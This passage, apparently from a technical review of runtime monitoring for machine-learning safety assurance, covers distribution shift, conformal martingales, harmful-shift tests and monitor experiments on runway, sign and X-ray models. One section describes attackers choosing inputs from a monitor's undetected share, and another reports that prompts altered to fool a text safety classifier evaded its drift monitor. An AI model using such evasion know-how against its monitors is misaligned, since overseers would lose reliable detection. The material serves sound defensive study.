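In world A, stop signs have become more common and a fifth of them are still hidden, so this is a label shift. In world B, one in six images without a visible sign still hides one, as in the test set, so this is a covariate shift. The images have the same distribution in both worlds, but the error rate has risen in world A and fallen in world B. More images would not help the developer tell the two worlds apart.

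If the developer knows which kind of shift has happened, reweighting the test results correctly estimates performance in operation. The weights are again ratios of operational to test probabilities, of the inputs under covariate shift and of the correct labels under label shift. Under covariate shift, the test must also have covered every kind of input that occurs in operation.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate the error rate in operation from the model's confidence. If the model is wrong on 10% of test images, they find the confidence score below which 10% of all test images fall. They then estimate the error rate in operation as the share of operational images below that score. This method did better than earlier ones on benchmarks, but it would give the same estimate in worlds A and B, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge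 that their method, like any other, must fail under some shifts.

The safer remedy is to obtain correct answers for a random sample of operational inputs. In a sample of 200, the developer would expect about 32 errors in world A and 12 in world B. In this example, someone would have to consult a map or visit the junctions to get the correct answers, because the images don't show the hidden signs.

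### Conformal p-values

No test can recognise every harmful shift, but a developer can limit how often a test for change raises a false alarm. A widely used method first gives each input a strangeness score. The score can be the size of the model's error if the right answer is available, or otherwise the distance to the nearest training image.

A conformal p-value turns the new score into a rank among the earlier ones:

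p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / total number of scores.

The total and the count of equal scores both include the new score. The random number u, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 4 of 1,000 scores are larger than the new one, no other score equals it and u is 0.5, p is (4 + 0.5 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.0045.

The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable for the same reason. If the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of one another. If the inputs become stranger,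 small p-values become more common.

### Test martingales and the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A single small p-value is weak evidence of a change, so a conformal test martingale combines the whole sequence of p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next p-value, the bettor chooses a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1.
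3. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = −1, the factor is 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40% and a p-value of 0.9 cuts it by 40%.
4. The monitor raises an alert if the wealth reaches 1/α.

If the scores are exchangeable, the average factor is 1 whatever the bet, so the expected wealth stays at 1. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality then gives

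Pr[the wealth ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. If that happened in more than 1% of runs, the average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests 100 independent batches, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. By contrast, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal test can reuse the same data at every step without a correction for multiple tests. Ville's bound slightly overstates the chance of a false alarm because the wealth usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows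 how to calculate lower thresholds numerically. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that includes these martingales, so developers don't have to write their own.

The guarantee applies to one monitor. If 10,000 cars each have a separate monitor, a limit of 1% allows 100 cars on average to raise a false alarm at some point. Restarting a monitor after an alert adds a new chance of a false alarm, of up to 1%.

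The inequality doesn't limit the detection delay. Suppose that after a change the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the bettor always chooses ε = −1. If the bettor's wealth is 1 when the change happens, the monitor raises an alert after about 21 inputs. But before the change, this bettor's wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per input. If the change comes after 1,000 ordinary inputs, the bettor first has to win back those losses, and the alert comes about 230 inputs after the change. Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by spreading the wealth over several bets, including ε = 0, which loses nothing.

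They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for a change at each possible starting time. It usually detects changes sooner, but guarantees only a minimum average number of inputs before a false alarm. In their experiments this minimum was 20,000. At that setting, a sign recogniser that reads 100,000 signs a year would raise at most about five false alarms a year on average, but a monitor that checks 15 camera frames a second could raise one about every 22 minutes.

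A martingale can also miss a change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change, even if the strangeness score uses full knowledge of the original distribution. No bet on the p-values could then detect the change, so wealth that stays low doesn't justify a claim in the assurance case that the input distribution is unchanged.

### Testing for harm instead of change

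A test for any change also raises alerts about harmless changes, such as the drop in the toy case's night share in summer. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests for a rise in the average loss. The loss can be any bounded measure of how bad a mistake is, so a developer could count a missed pedestrian as 20 times worse than a false detection.

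The method computes an upper confidence limit on the test loss, adds a tolerance, and raises an alert if a lower confidence limit on the operational loss exceeds the sum. The lower limit must remain valid however often the developer checks it. If each limit has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

The sign recogniser misread 1.95% of the test images. The upper confidence limit on this rate is 2.1% and the tolerance is one percentage point, so the alert comes when the developer is confident that the operational error rate exceeds 3.1%. At the winter error rate of 10.5%, a single check using a simple confidence formula (Hoeffding's inequality) would require about 480 signs whose correct readings are known. Continuous checking with the same formula would require more, but formulas that account for the low variance of rare errors can require fewer.

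This test needs independent data and at least some correct answers, though the answers can arrive late. It doesn't require the operational distribution to stay constant, so it suits gradual drift. However, the signs with known answers must be representative. If the answers come from a map of permanent signs, the test can't detect a rise in errors on temporary signs at roadworks.

When the distribution drifts, the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so low losses in autumn can mask a rise in winter. After 10,000 signs at an error rate of 1.95%, the recogniser would have to read over 1,550 more at 10.5% before the average passed 3.1%, even if the developer knew the average exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a version that starts a new test at each step and raises an alert when any of them does. It detects late changes sooner, but it guarantees a minimum average time to a false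 alarm instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger, more harmful rises in loss.

This test can serve as a safety performance indicator for goal G1 (that the recogniser misreads at most 2% of signs), because an alert counts against the performance claim itself. For this use, the manufacturer should set a fixed limit of 2%, which the method also allows. A drift test on the night share is still useful, because it needs no right answers and may detect winter before enough of them arrive for this test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests for a harmful rise in average loss. Prediction-powered methods need fewer right answers because they combine a few with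 many answers predicted by a model.

### Allowing for harmless shifts

Prinster and colleagues developed a martingale that adapts to some changes in the inputs. They illustrate it with a model that predicts patients' risk of sepsis. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the predictions remain good, because the training data include many of them and their risk is easier to predict. A much older population, or a new microbe that is dangerous to children, could make the predictions unreliable.

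The method weights the earlier scores when it computes each p-value. If young adults become twice as common, their scores count double. A second model estimates these weights by learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The martingale then tests two assumptions together, that the relation between inputs and right answers is unchanged and that the weights are correct. An alert means that at least one of these assumptions is false.

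A separate martingale tracks only the inputs. If both it and the weighted martingale raise alerts, the method diagnoses a covariate shift too severe to adapt to. If only the weighted martingale does, the method diagnoses a concept shift, such as the new microbe. The second diagnosis is weaker because the input martingale may have missed a change, so an engineer should treat it as a suggestion about where to look first.

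In tests on three datasets, the weighted and ordinary martingales detected concept shifts after 115 to 192 inputs on average, while a comparable version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 475 to 813. Here too, the martingales need correct labels for the inputs, and they don't measure how much harm a shift does.

The false-alarm guarantee also requires bag sufficiency, the assumption that the next observation may depend on which values have already occurred but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption, and the corrected version gives a counterexample with three observations. The correction doesn't affect the main application, because the covariate shift that the method tests for satisfies the assumption automatically.

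The weights are a bigger practical concern. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used similar weights with four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. For three of them, the weighting model could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every weight fell to its lower limit and the method could not adapt. Reducing each input to 32 numbers helped in the one kind of shift where Leong measured the effect. A developer should therefore check the weights before relying on an adaptive monitor.

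### Tests for harm without right answers

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be. They flag inputs with a high predicted error and raise an alert if the share of flagged inputs rises too far.

Suppose the first model makes large errors on 10% of test inputs. The second model flags 8% of the inputs correctly and another 2% wrongly. In operation, the flagged share rises from 10% to 15%. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, at least 13% of inputs have large errors, and the alert is justified. But if a wet road merely makes easy images look difficult, the extra 5% may all be wrong flags. Amoukou and colleagues prove their false-alarm guarantee assuming that wrong flags do not become more common. They don't claim that this assumption always holds exactly,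 but report that realistic shifts violated it only slightly. In operation, wrong flags usually made up less than 25% of all flags, though sometimes as much as 40%.

The images have the same distribution in worlds A and B, so any test that uses only images has the same chance of raising an alert in each. If a developer tolerates an error rate of 10%, an alert is correct in world A and false in world B. A test with at most a 1% chance of a false alert in world B therefore has at most a 1% chance of detecting the harm in world A. Doing better requires assuming that one of the worlds doesn't occur.

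*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method for detecting harmful shifts. It samples alternative versions of the model's last layer and measures how strongly their answers disagree with the original model's on new inputs. The guarantee of detection depends on assumptions about both the shift and the correct answers.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, explains that accuracy changes when inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that no statistic computed without the correct answers can detect this directly. It therefore proposes raising an alert only when the inputs change and the model's confidence drops. Compared with testing for input change alone, this raised the share of harmless shifts that caused no alert from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. The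 change is worthwhile where false alarms are the main problem, but no alert will be raised if the model stays confident while it is wrong.

The table compares the methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Method | Needs right answers in operation? | What an alert indicates | What the false-alarm limit assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Depends on the score | The scores have changed | Exchangeable scores |
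| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes, for some inputs | Average loss has risen beyond the tolerance | Independent data and a bounded loss |
| Prinster and colleagues | Yes | The relation between inputs and answers has changed, or the weights are wrong | Bag sufficiency and correct weights |
| Amoukou and colleagues | No | Large errors have become more common | Wrong flags have not become more common |

When correct answers are available, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas seems to give the best support for a performance claim, because its assumptions are the easiest to check. Tests that don't use correct answers are better suited to early warning, with a sample of correct answers collected after each alert.

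### How many alerts are correct

A per-input monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. A camera that takes 15 frames a second produces 54,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of them rejects about 540 good frames an hour.

Suppose 0.05% of frames are out of scope and the monitor detects 99% of those. In an hour, 27 frames are out of scope and the monitor rejects about 26.7 of them, along with about 540 good frames. Only about 5% of its alerts are correct:

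(0.0005 × 0.99) / (0.0005 × 0.99 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 4.7%.

Improving detection to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. A driver who receives 19 false alarms for every correct one will probably learn to ignore them, so an argument that relies on the driver's response needs a limit on the share of false alerts as well as a detection rate.

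The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If it only discards the frame and uses the next one, 540 rejections an hour may be harmless, but if each rejection triggers emergency braking, even one an hour is too many.

The developer could require three rejected frames in a row before raising an alert. If mistakes in different frames were independent, a false run of three would begin about once in 18 hours. But consecutive frames are similar. If a wrongly rejected frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about 44 false runs of three or more begin each hour, so the driver would still receive a false alert more often than every minute and a half.

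### Correlated frames

Similar frames also invalidate the guarantees for martingales. Suppose 10% of the training images are at least as strange as a view inside a tunnel. When the car enters a tunnel, every frame has a p-value of about 0.1, and a bettor with ε = −1 gains 40% on each frame. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 100 after 14 frames, in less than a second. Tunnels are inside the envelope and in the training data, so this is a false alarm. Ville's inequality still holds, but the frames are not exchangeable, because tunnel frames arrive together instead of scattered through the drive.

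Koutsoukos warns in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that with such time-correlated inputs, the martingale grows continuously even if every input resembles the training data. One remedy in his slides is to compute the martingale only over a short sliding window, so that old evidence doesn't accumulate. But the p-values are no longer guaranteed to be independent or uniformly distributed, so the developer has to set the threshold by experiment.

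His other remedy generates many slightly different versions of each frame and runs the martingale on those. The versions are exchangeable with one another, but not necessarily with the training images. All versions of a tunnel frame may have p-values near 0.1, which would cause the same false alarm. This method also needs a threshold tested on realistic drives.

A developer who wants to keep the mathematical guarantee can test less often. Results taken once per sign, or as one daily summary for the whole fleet, are closer to independent than results from 15 frames a second. Detection takes longer, so this approach suits slow drift better than a sudden camera failure. Seasons can still make neighbouring days alike, and the developer should check for this too.

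Calibration on realistic data also matters for ordinary drift tests. Leong compared a sliding window of classifier scores with a reference sample. The false alarm rate was 5.4 times its usual level on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

Dependence can also come from the monitor itself. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, study a martingale that triggers updates to a forecasting system and is computed from the scores that system produces. On artificial exchangeable data, their monitor raised an alert in at most 1 of 60 runs, so its implementation appeared sound. They argue that the exchangeability of real data is rarely measured, and recommend testing such monitors on data where nothing has changed. A vehicle manufacturer could do this by replaying ordinary drives, including tunnels and nightfall, and counting the alerts.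 *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) also questions the guarantee for systems that adapt in operation.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Leong lists adversarial adaptation among the ways operational inputs can stop resembling the data used for calibration. A detection rate of 99% is an average over a particular population of inputs. An adversary may choose only inputs from the undetected 1% instead of sampling at random from that population. The detection rate is then zero, even though the original measurement was correct.

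The statistical tests don't guarantee detection of deliberately chosen inputs either. A martingale limits false alarms while the scores are exchangeable, but this doesn't limit how long it takes to detect such inputs. A few harmful inputs among thousands of ordinary ones may barely change the average loss. An attacker who chooses inputs based on the component's earlier answers also violates the independence that Podkopaev and Ramdas assume.

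The assurance case should therefore list the absence of deliberate manipulation as a separate assumption and support it with security evidence, such as controls on who can supply inputs. The manufacturer can't control who alters a sign on a public road, so it also needs safeguards that don't depend on the image, such as the map-based speed cap.

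## Controlled experiments: how well monitors find bad inputs and drift

No monitor can catch every bad input, but a developer can measure how many a particular monitor catches. In a controlled experiment, researchers themselves alter the data and know the right answer for every input, so they can count the errors a monitor misses and the good inputs it wrongly rejects.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

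Dario and colleagues did this for their model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their system runs three monitors in series.

1. The envelope monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone.
2. The image monitor rejects an image with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or quantity of edges.
3. The feature monitor works after the model has run. For each runway the model reports, it reads the numbers in the last layer before the output. The team had grouped these numbers for correct detections in the training images and recorded the range of values in each group. The monitor rejects an image whose numbers lie outside all these ranges.

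The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 runways that the model had never seen. The team counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A reported position counted as correct only if its overlap with the true position was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

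Three measures describe what a monitor does, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the model's error rate on the images the monitors accept.

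| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Envelope + image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Envelope + feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image + feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
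| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors halve the residual hazard, but largely by rejecting 41% of the images. The model is almost as likely to be wrong on the images they accept as it was without monitors (17.7% against 20.2%). Only the feature monitor clearly beat rejecting the same number of images at random, with a safety gain of 4.0% against 2.1%. The envelope monitor gained 4.6% against 4.1% for random rejection, and the image monitor gained 4.1% against 3.9%. Both of these differences are small enough to be chance.

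The envelope monitor is still necessary, because the assurance case doesn't cover images from outside the landing cone. The system has to reject them even if the model would have been right, so the loss of availability from this monitor is largely due to the number of such images in the test set. The image monitor's rejections are harder to justify. If it cut off the most extreme 1% at both ends of all four properties, it would reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected 19% of the test images, probably because the new runways look different from the 22 in the training set.

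Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary because their combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. The separate gains add up to 12.7%, while the combined gain is 9.7%. If the three monitors caught errors independently, the combined gain would be about 10.2%, so their overlap is roughly what chance would produce. The team also considers the availability too low for safety-critical systems.

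### The same monitors on degraded images

In a second experiment, the team degraded the same images in five ways (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three levels. The envelope monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table gives some of the results, converted into the shares of the model's errors and of its correct answers that each monitor rejected.

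| Images | Model's error rate | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct answers rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
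| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image monitor rejects wrong and correct answers at nearly the same rate in every row. It detects degradation and catches errors only because it rejects almost all images once they are degraded enough. Dario and colleagues accept this because such images should be rare. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the model's error rate, but the monitor rejects no more of these images than of ordinary ones.

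The envelope requires clear daylight, so the monitor should reject every foggy image. The dataset has no weather records for the envelope monitor to check, so only the image monitor can enforce this condition. It accepts 60% of the images with mild fog.

The feature monitor does worse than random rejection on severe noise, probably because it examines only the runways that the model reports, and in heavy noise the model often reports none. The results on undegraded images support this explanation. The published precision and recall imply that the model reported no runway on at least 8% of those images, and the feature monitor's safety gain of 4.0% is too small to include all of them. Every test image contains a runway, and the envelope requires one to be visible, so an empty answer is always wrong. A rule that rejects empty answers would have had about twice the feature monitor's safety gain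 without reducing availability.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The image monitor is designed to detect unusual images, but the aircraft must be protected from the model's wrong answers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that unusual images and images the model gets wrong are different sets, and that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect the model's errors.

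One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It correctly classifies 93.7% of the original test images and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose half the images are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect detector of unusual images rejects all the brightened ones. It scores 100% at detecting unusual images, but as a safety monitor it catches only 76% of the network's errors, because the rest are among the originals. Four out of five images it rejects would have been classified correctly.

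The example also shows that the line between usual and unusual images is arbitrary. The network is right on 55% of images at the next brightness level and on 38% at the one after that. Guérin and colleagues note that only the training images are unambiguously familiar. The line is clearer for unfamiliar classes. If a network trained only on classes such as cats and trucks is given a photograph of a dinosaur, it can't be right, so rejecting the photograph is always justified. However, the network still makes errors on familiar images.

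The team tested six monitors on two kinds of network with 27 sets of unusual images, which contained unfamiliar classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. Very good scores for detecting unusual images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on those scores did not identify the one that caught the most errors. A monitor also improved if its developers first removed the training images that the network misclassified. Dario and colleagues followed this advice when they built their feature monitor using only correct detections.

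A developer who relies on a monitor to catch errors therefore has to measure how many errors it catches. In their stop-sign argument, Kläs and colleagues credit the monitor with the share of the component's misses that it flags. A published detection rate for unusual images, however high, cannot replace that share. The share is also specific to one model, so the developer has to measure it again after retraining. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) scores monitors the same way and adds that even the training data often contain images that the model gets wrong.

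*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "model scope" differently. It counts an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its answer is known to depend. A system can check for these features in flight, when it can't check whether the answer is right. But a model might represent the right features and still get the runway's position wrong, so it is also necessary to measure what share of errors this kind of monitor catches.

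### Training a monitor on degraded images

A monitor can also learn directly which conditions cause errors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed at York and tested on a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clear images.

They took 4,110 test images and added haze and blur, each at five levels including none. The haze formula mixes every pixel x with a haze colour C:

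x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

At the highest level, ε was 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. The 25 combinations of haze and blur gave 25 datasets, or 102,750 images in all. The team ran the classifier on each dataset and labelled all the images in it by the result:

- accuracy of at least 70%: drive normally (15 datasets)
- accuracy from 40% to 70%: limit the speed (7 datasets)
- accuracy below 40%: stop, or hand over to a person (3 datasets).

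A second network then learned to predict the label from the image alone. It was right on 92% of the test images. A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would have been right on 60%.

Each label leads directly to a response, which suits an assurance case. But the label describes a condition, not an individual answer. If the classifier is right on 72% of images at some level of haze, all of them are labelled "drive normally", including the 28% that it misreads. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would therefore let many errors through, and the 70% threshold needs its own justification in the safety case. Vardal and colleagues chose their thresholds for illustration and warn that different ones could lead to more missed hazards or more false warnings.

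Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the most dangerous mistake, which is giving a milder answer when the right one is "stop". Only 12% of the images are labelled "stop", so a monitor could miss two thirds of them and still be right on 92% of all images. The developer should report how often the monitor makes this mistake.

The 92% figure is probably too high for new signs. The team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so almost every sign in the test set also appeared in the training set with a different amount of haze or blur. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all images of a runway in the same set. The York monitor was also tested only on haze and blur, the two degradations it was trained on. Vardal and colleagues plan to use more realistic degradations, since real haze and dirt do not affect every part of an image equally.

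### SafeML and its threshold

SafeML, a method introduced in 2020, needs no examples of degraded images. It measures how far the data in operation have moved from the training data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. During training, store the cumulative distribution of each feature for each class. For brightness, this is a curve that gives the share of images with brightness up to each value.
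2. In operation, collect a batch of inputs and sort them by the class that the model assigns.
3. Draw the same curves for the batch and measure their distance from the stored ones.
4. Trust the model's answers if the distance is below a threshold.

One measure of the distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between two curves. If half of the training images but 80% of the batch have a brightness below 100, the distance is at least 0.3. Another, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

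The user has to choose the threshold, which is difficult because a distance of 0.3 in brightness might leave one model's accuracy unchanged and ruin another's. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), which extends the method to time series, reports that the original experiments found a correlation between distance and performance. That correlation helps the developer only if it also holds for changes the experiments didn't include.

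The right alarm threshold also depends on the batch size. With n independent values from an unchanged distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the true curve exceeds about 1.36/√n in one batch out of 20. That is 0.27 for a batch of 25 and 0.07 for a batch of 400. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore cause almost constant false alarms with the small batch and very few with the large one. However, the large batch takes 16 times as long to collect. Researchers have proposed ways to set the threshold automatically, but *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the approach to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

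Another extension combines SafeML's warnings with other data about the vehicle. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles closely following a lead vehicle. A network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML compares the colours of each sign image with those of training images from the predicted class. SafeML flags the image if the difference is statistically significant (p at most 0.01) in the red, green or blue channel. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors.

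Without the flag, the Bayesian network gave "fully safe" a probability of 42% whenever the speed was within the limit that the sign reader reported, even if the reader had misread the sign. The flag raised the probability of "critical failure of the learned component" from 4% to 54%, making it the most likely state, and the vehicle switched to a simpler cruise control.

These figures show that the Bayesian network responds to the flag, but there is much less evidence that the flag is reliable. The team concentrated on images that the sign reader had misread, and the results table has only ten rows. SafeML flagged all six misread signs in the table, but also two of the four that it lists as correctly read. The accompanying text treats one of the two unflagged signs as misread, which doesn't match the table. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge occasional missed errors and describe the false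 alarms as non-disruptive. A vehicle that falls back to simple cruise control at half the signs it reads correctly would gain little from reading signs, so the method needs a false alarm rate measured on a large sample of correctly read signs.

The comparison may also be too sensitive. One photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than hundreds of photographs pooled together, so even an ordinary image could differ significantly from the pool. Colour curves also don't record where the colours are in the image. Signs for 30 and 80 km/h have almost the same amounts of red, white and black, so SafeML would have difficulty detecting a confusion between them in good light.

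### Drift tests on safety classifiers

Leong studied drift tests on four classifiers that score how likely each text prompt is to be harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 and raised an alert if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance crossed a threshold. The four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 streams, and Leong paired each with a control that contained only harmless prompts.

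The monitor raised an alert in all 800 streams. Leong counts a detection only if the alert came after the change and the control raised no alert. This was true of 694 streams (86.8%), and the other 106 were false alarms. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, so the alert typically came when about 40% of the prompts in the window came from after the change. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. For paraphrased requests, it was about 28 prompts with one small classifier and 86 with one large one.

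The monitor raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of control streams, depending on the classifier. Each control stream had 500 prompts, but the monitor could raise an alert only during the last 300 or, with the larger window, the last 100. The highest rate amounts to one false alarm in about 2,100 monitored prompts, or nearly 50 a day for a service that screens 100,000 prompts daily. The true rate may be higher because Leong also used the control prompts to set the thresholds. On mixed but harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, the fivefold rise mentioned earlier, and recalibrating the threshold brought it down to 2.6%.

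These delays apply to a sudden and complete change. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the same kind of test raised an alert in at least 80% of streams only when the changed share reached 20%, and it took about 365 prompts. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. Leong does not claim that this test is robust, because its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

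Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether monitors detect a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The first 500 prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so even a classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would trigger the alert. A monitor can also miss a classifier's failures. Twenty-two harmful prompts that had been altered to fool one of the classifiers received mostly low scores, like harmless prompts, and that classifier's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 trials.

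Leong also tested whether the system could recover after an alert. A conformal prediction layer replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of possible labels. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, is meant to be 90%. Paraphrased harmful requests lowered coverage for one classifier from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting the calibration data raised it to 78.5%. Reweighting barely changed coverage for the three classifiers whose weights all fell to the lower limit. Leong measured the effect of reducing the inputs to 32 numbers for only one kind of change, where coverage for the two large classifiers rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and from 69% to 89.5%.

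The only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", so a set containing both is always correct but does not classify the prompt. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so some of the recovered coverage may come from these sets. A developer who wants to use such a layer as a fallback needs to know how many prompts it would pass to a person.

### Drift in chest X-rays

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a drift alert responds to harm or merely to change. The experiment used two public neural networks that estimate the probabilities of five findings in a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. One drift test monitored each network's internal features, compressed to 64 numbers, and another its five outputs before they were converted to probabilities.

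The central test changed the features without changing the outputs. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and its output is a + b. If a rises by 1 and b falls by 1, the output stays the same. The real networks have 1,024 features and five outputs of interest, so the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting those outputs. The team made six changes of this kind. The feature test raised an alert for all six, and the output test raised none. All six alerts were useless because every X-ray received the same result as before.

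The team also altered the images in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, rotation, blur and covering the centre. The feature test raised an alert in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Some of these changes did little harm, so neither figure is a success rate.

The team tested which signals predicted harm, measured as the change in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The best predictor was how far the average predicted probabilities had moved. The feature signals did no better than always guessing the average harm seen in training. But when harm was measured as a loss in the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, a feature signal predicted it best.

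This can happen because the measures respond to different failures. If a network raises its estimate for every patient by the same amount before converting it to a probability, the ranking of patients stays the same, but more of the healthy patients cross the threshold for treatment. Developers should therefore choose a monitor using the measure of harm that fits the performance claim in the assurance case.

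Neither network met the team's own quality standard on these X-rays, and Badea and colleagues make no claim about clinical safety. Their result about the six feature changes doesn't depend on the quality of the networks, because it follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. However, real X-rays may never produce such changes, so the experiment doesn't show how common useless alerts would be in a hospital.

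### Shifts that the experimenter chose

*Failing Loudly*, a 2019 benchmark by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, found that the chance of detecting a shift depends on the kind of shift and on how the test represents the data. An average detection rate therefore depends on which shifts the researchers include. For example, the image monitor of Dario and colleagues caught between 16% (medium frosted blur) and 100% (noise) of the runway detector's errors.

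The experiments also do not measure how often each shift would occur in use. Dario and colleagues made equal numbers of foggy, noisy and blurred images, but these conditions will not be equally common for a real camera. The developer needs a separate estimate of these frequencies before claiming a single detection rate in the assurance case.

Researchers can make the test harder by using kinds of change that they left out when building the monitor. To predict harm, Badea and colleagues fitted each predictor on nine families of image changes and tested it on the tenth, though all ten came from a list the team had written. Researchers could test the York monitor in a similar way by training it on haze and blur, then running it on images taken at night.

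Some studies use a change that nobody designed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, along with artificial changes. It found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect data drift, and that detection depended heavily on sample size and patient characteristics. Because the pandemic was a single event, a monitor that detects it may still miss the next unexpected change.

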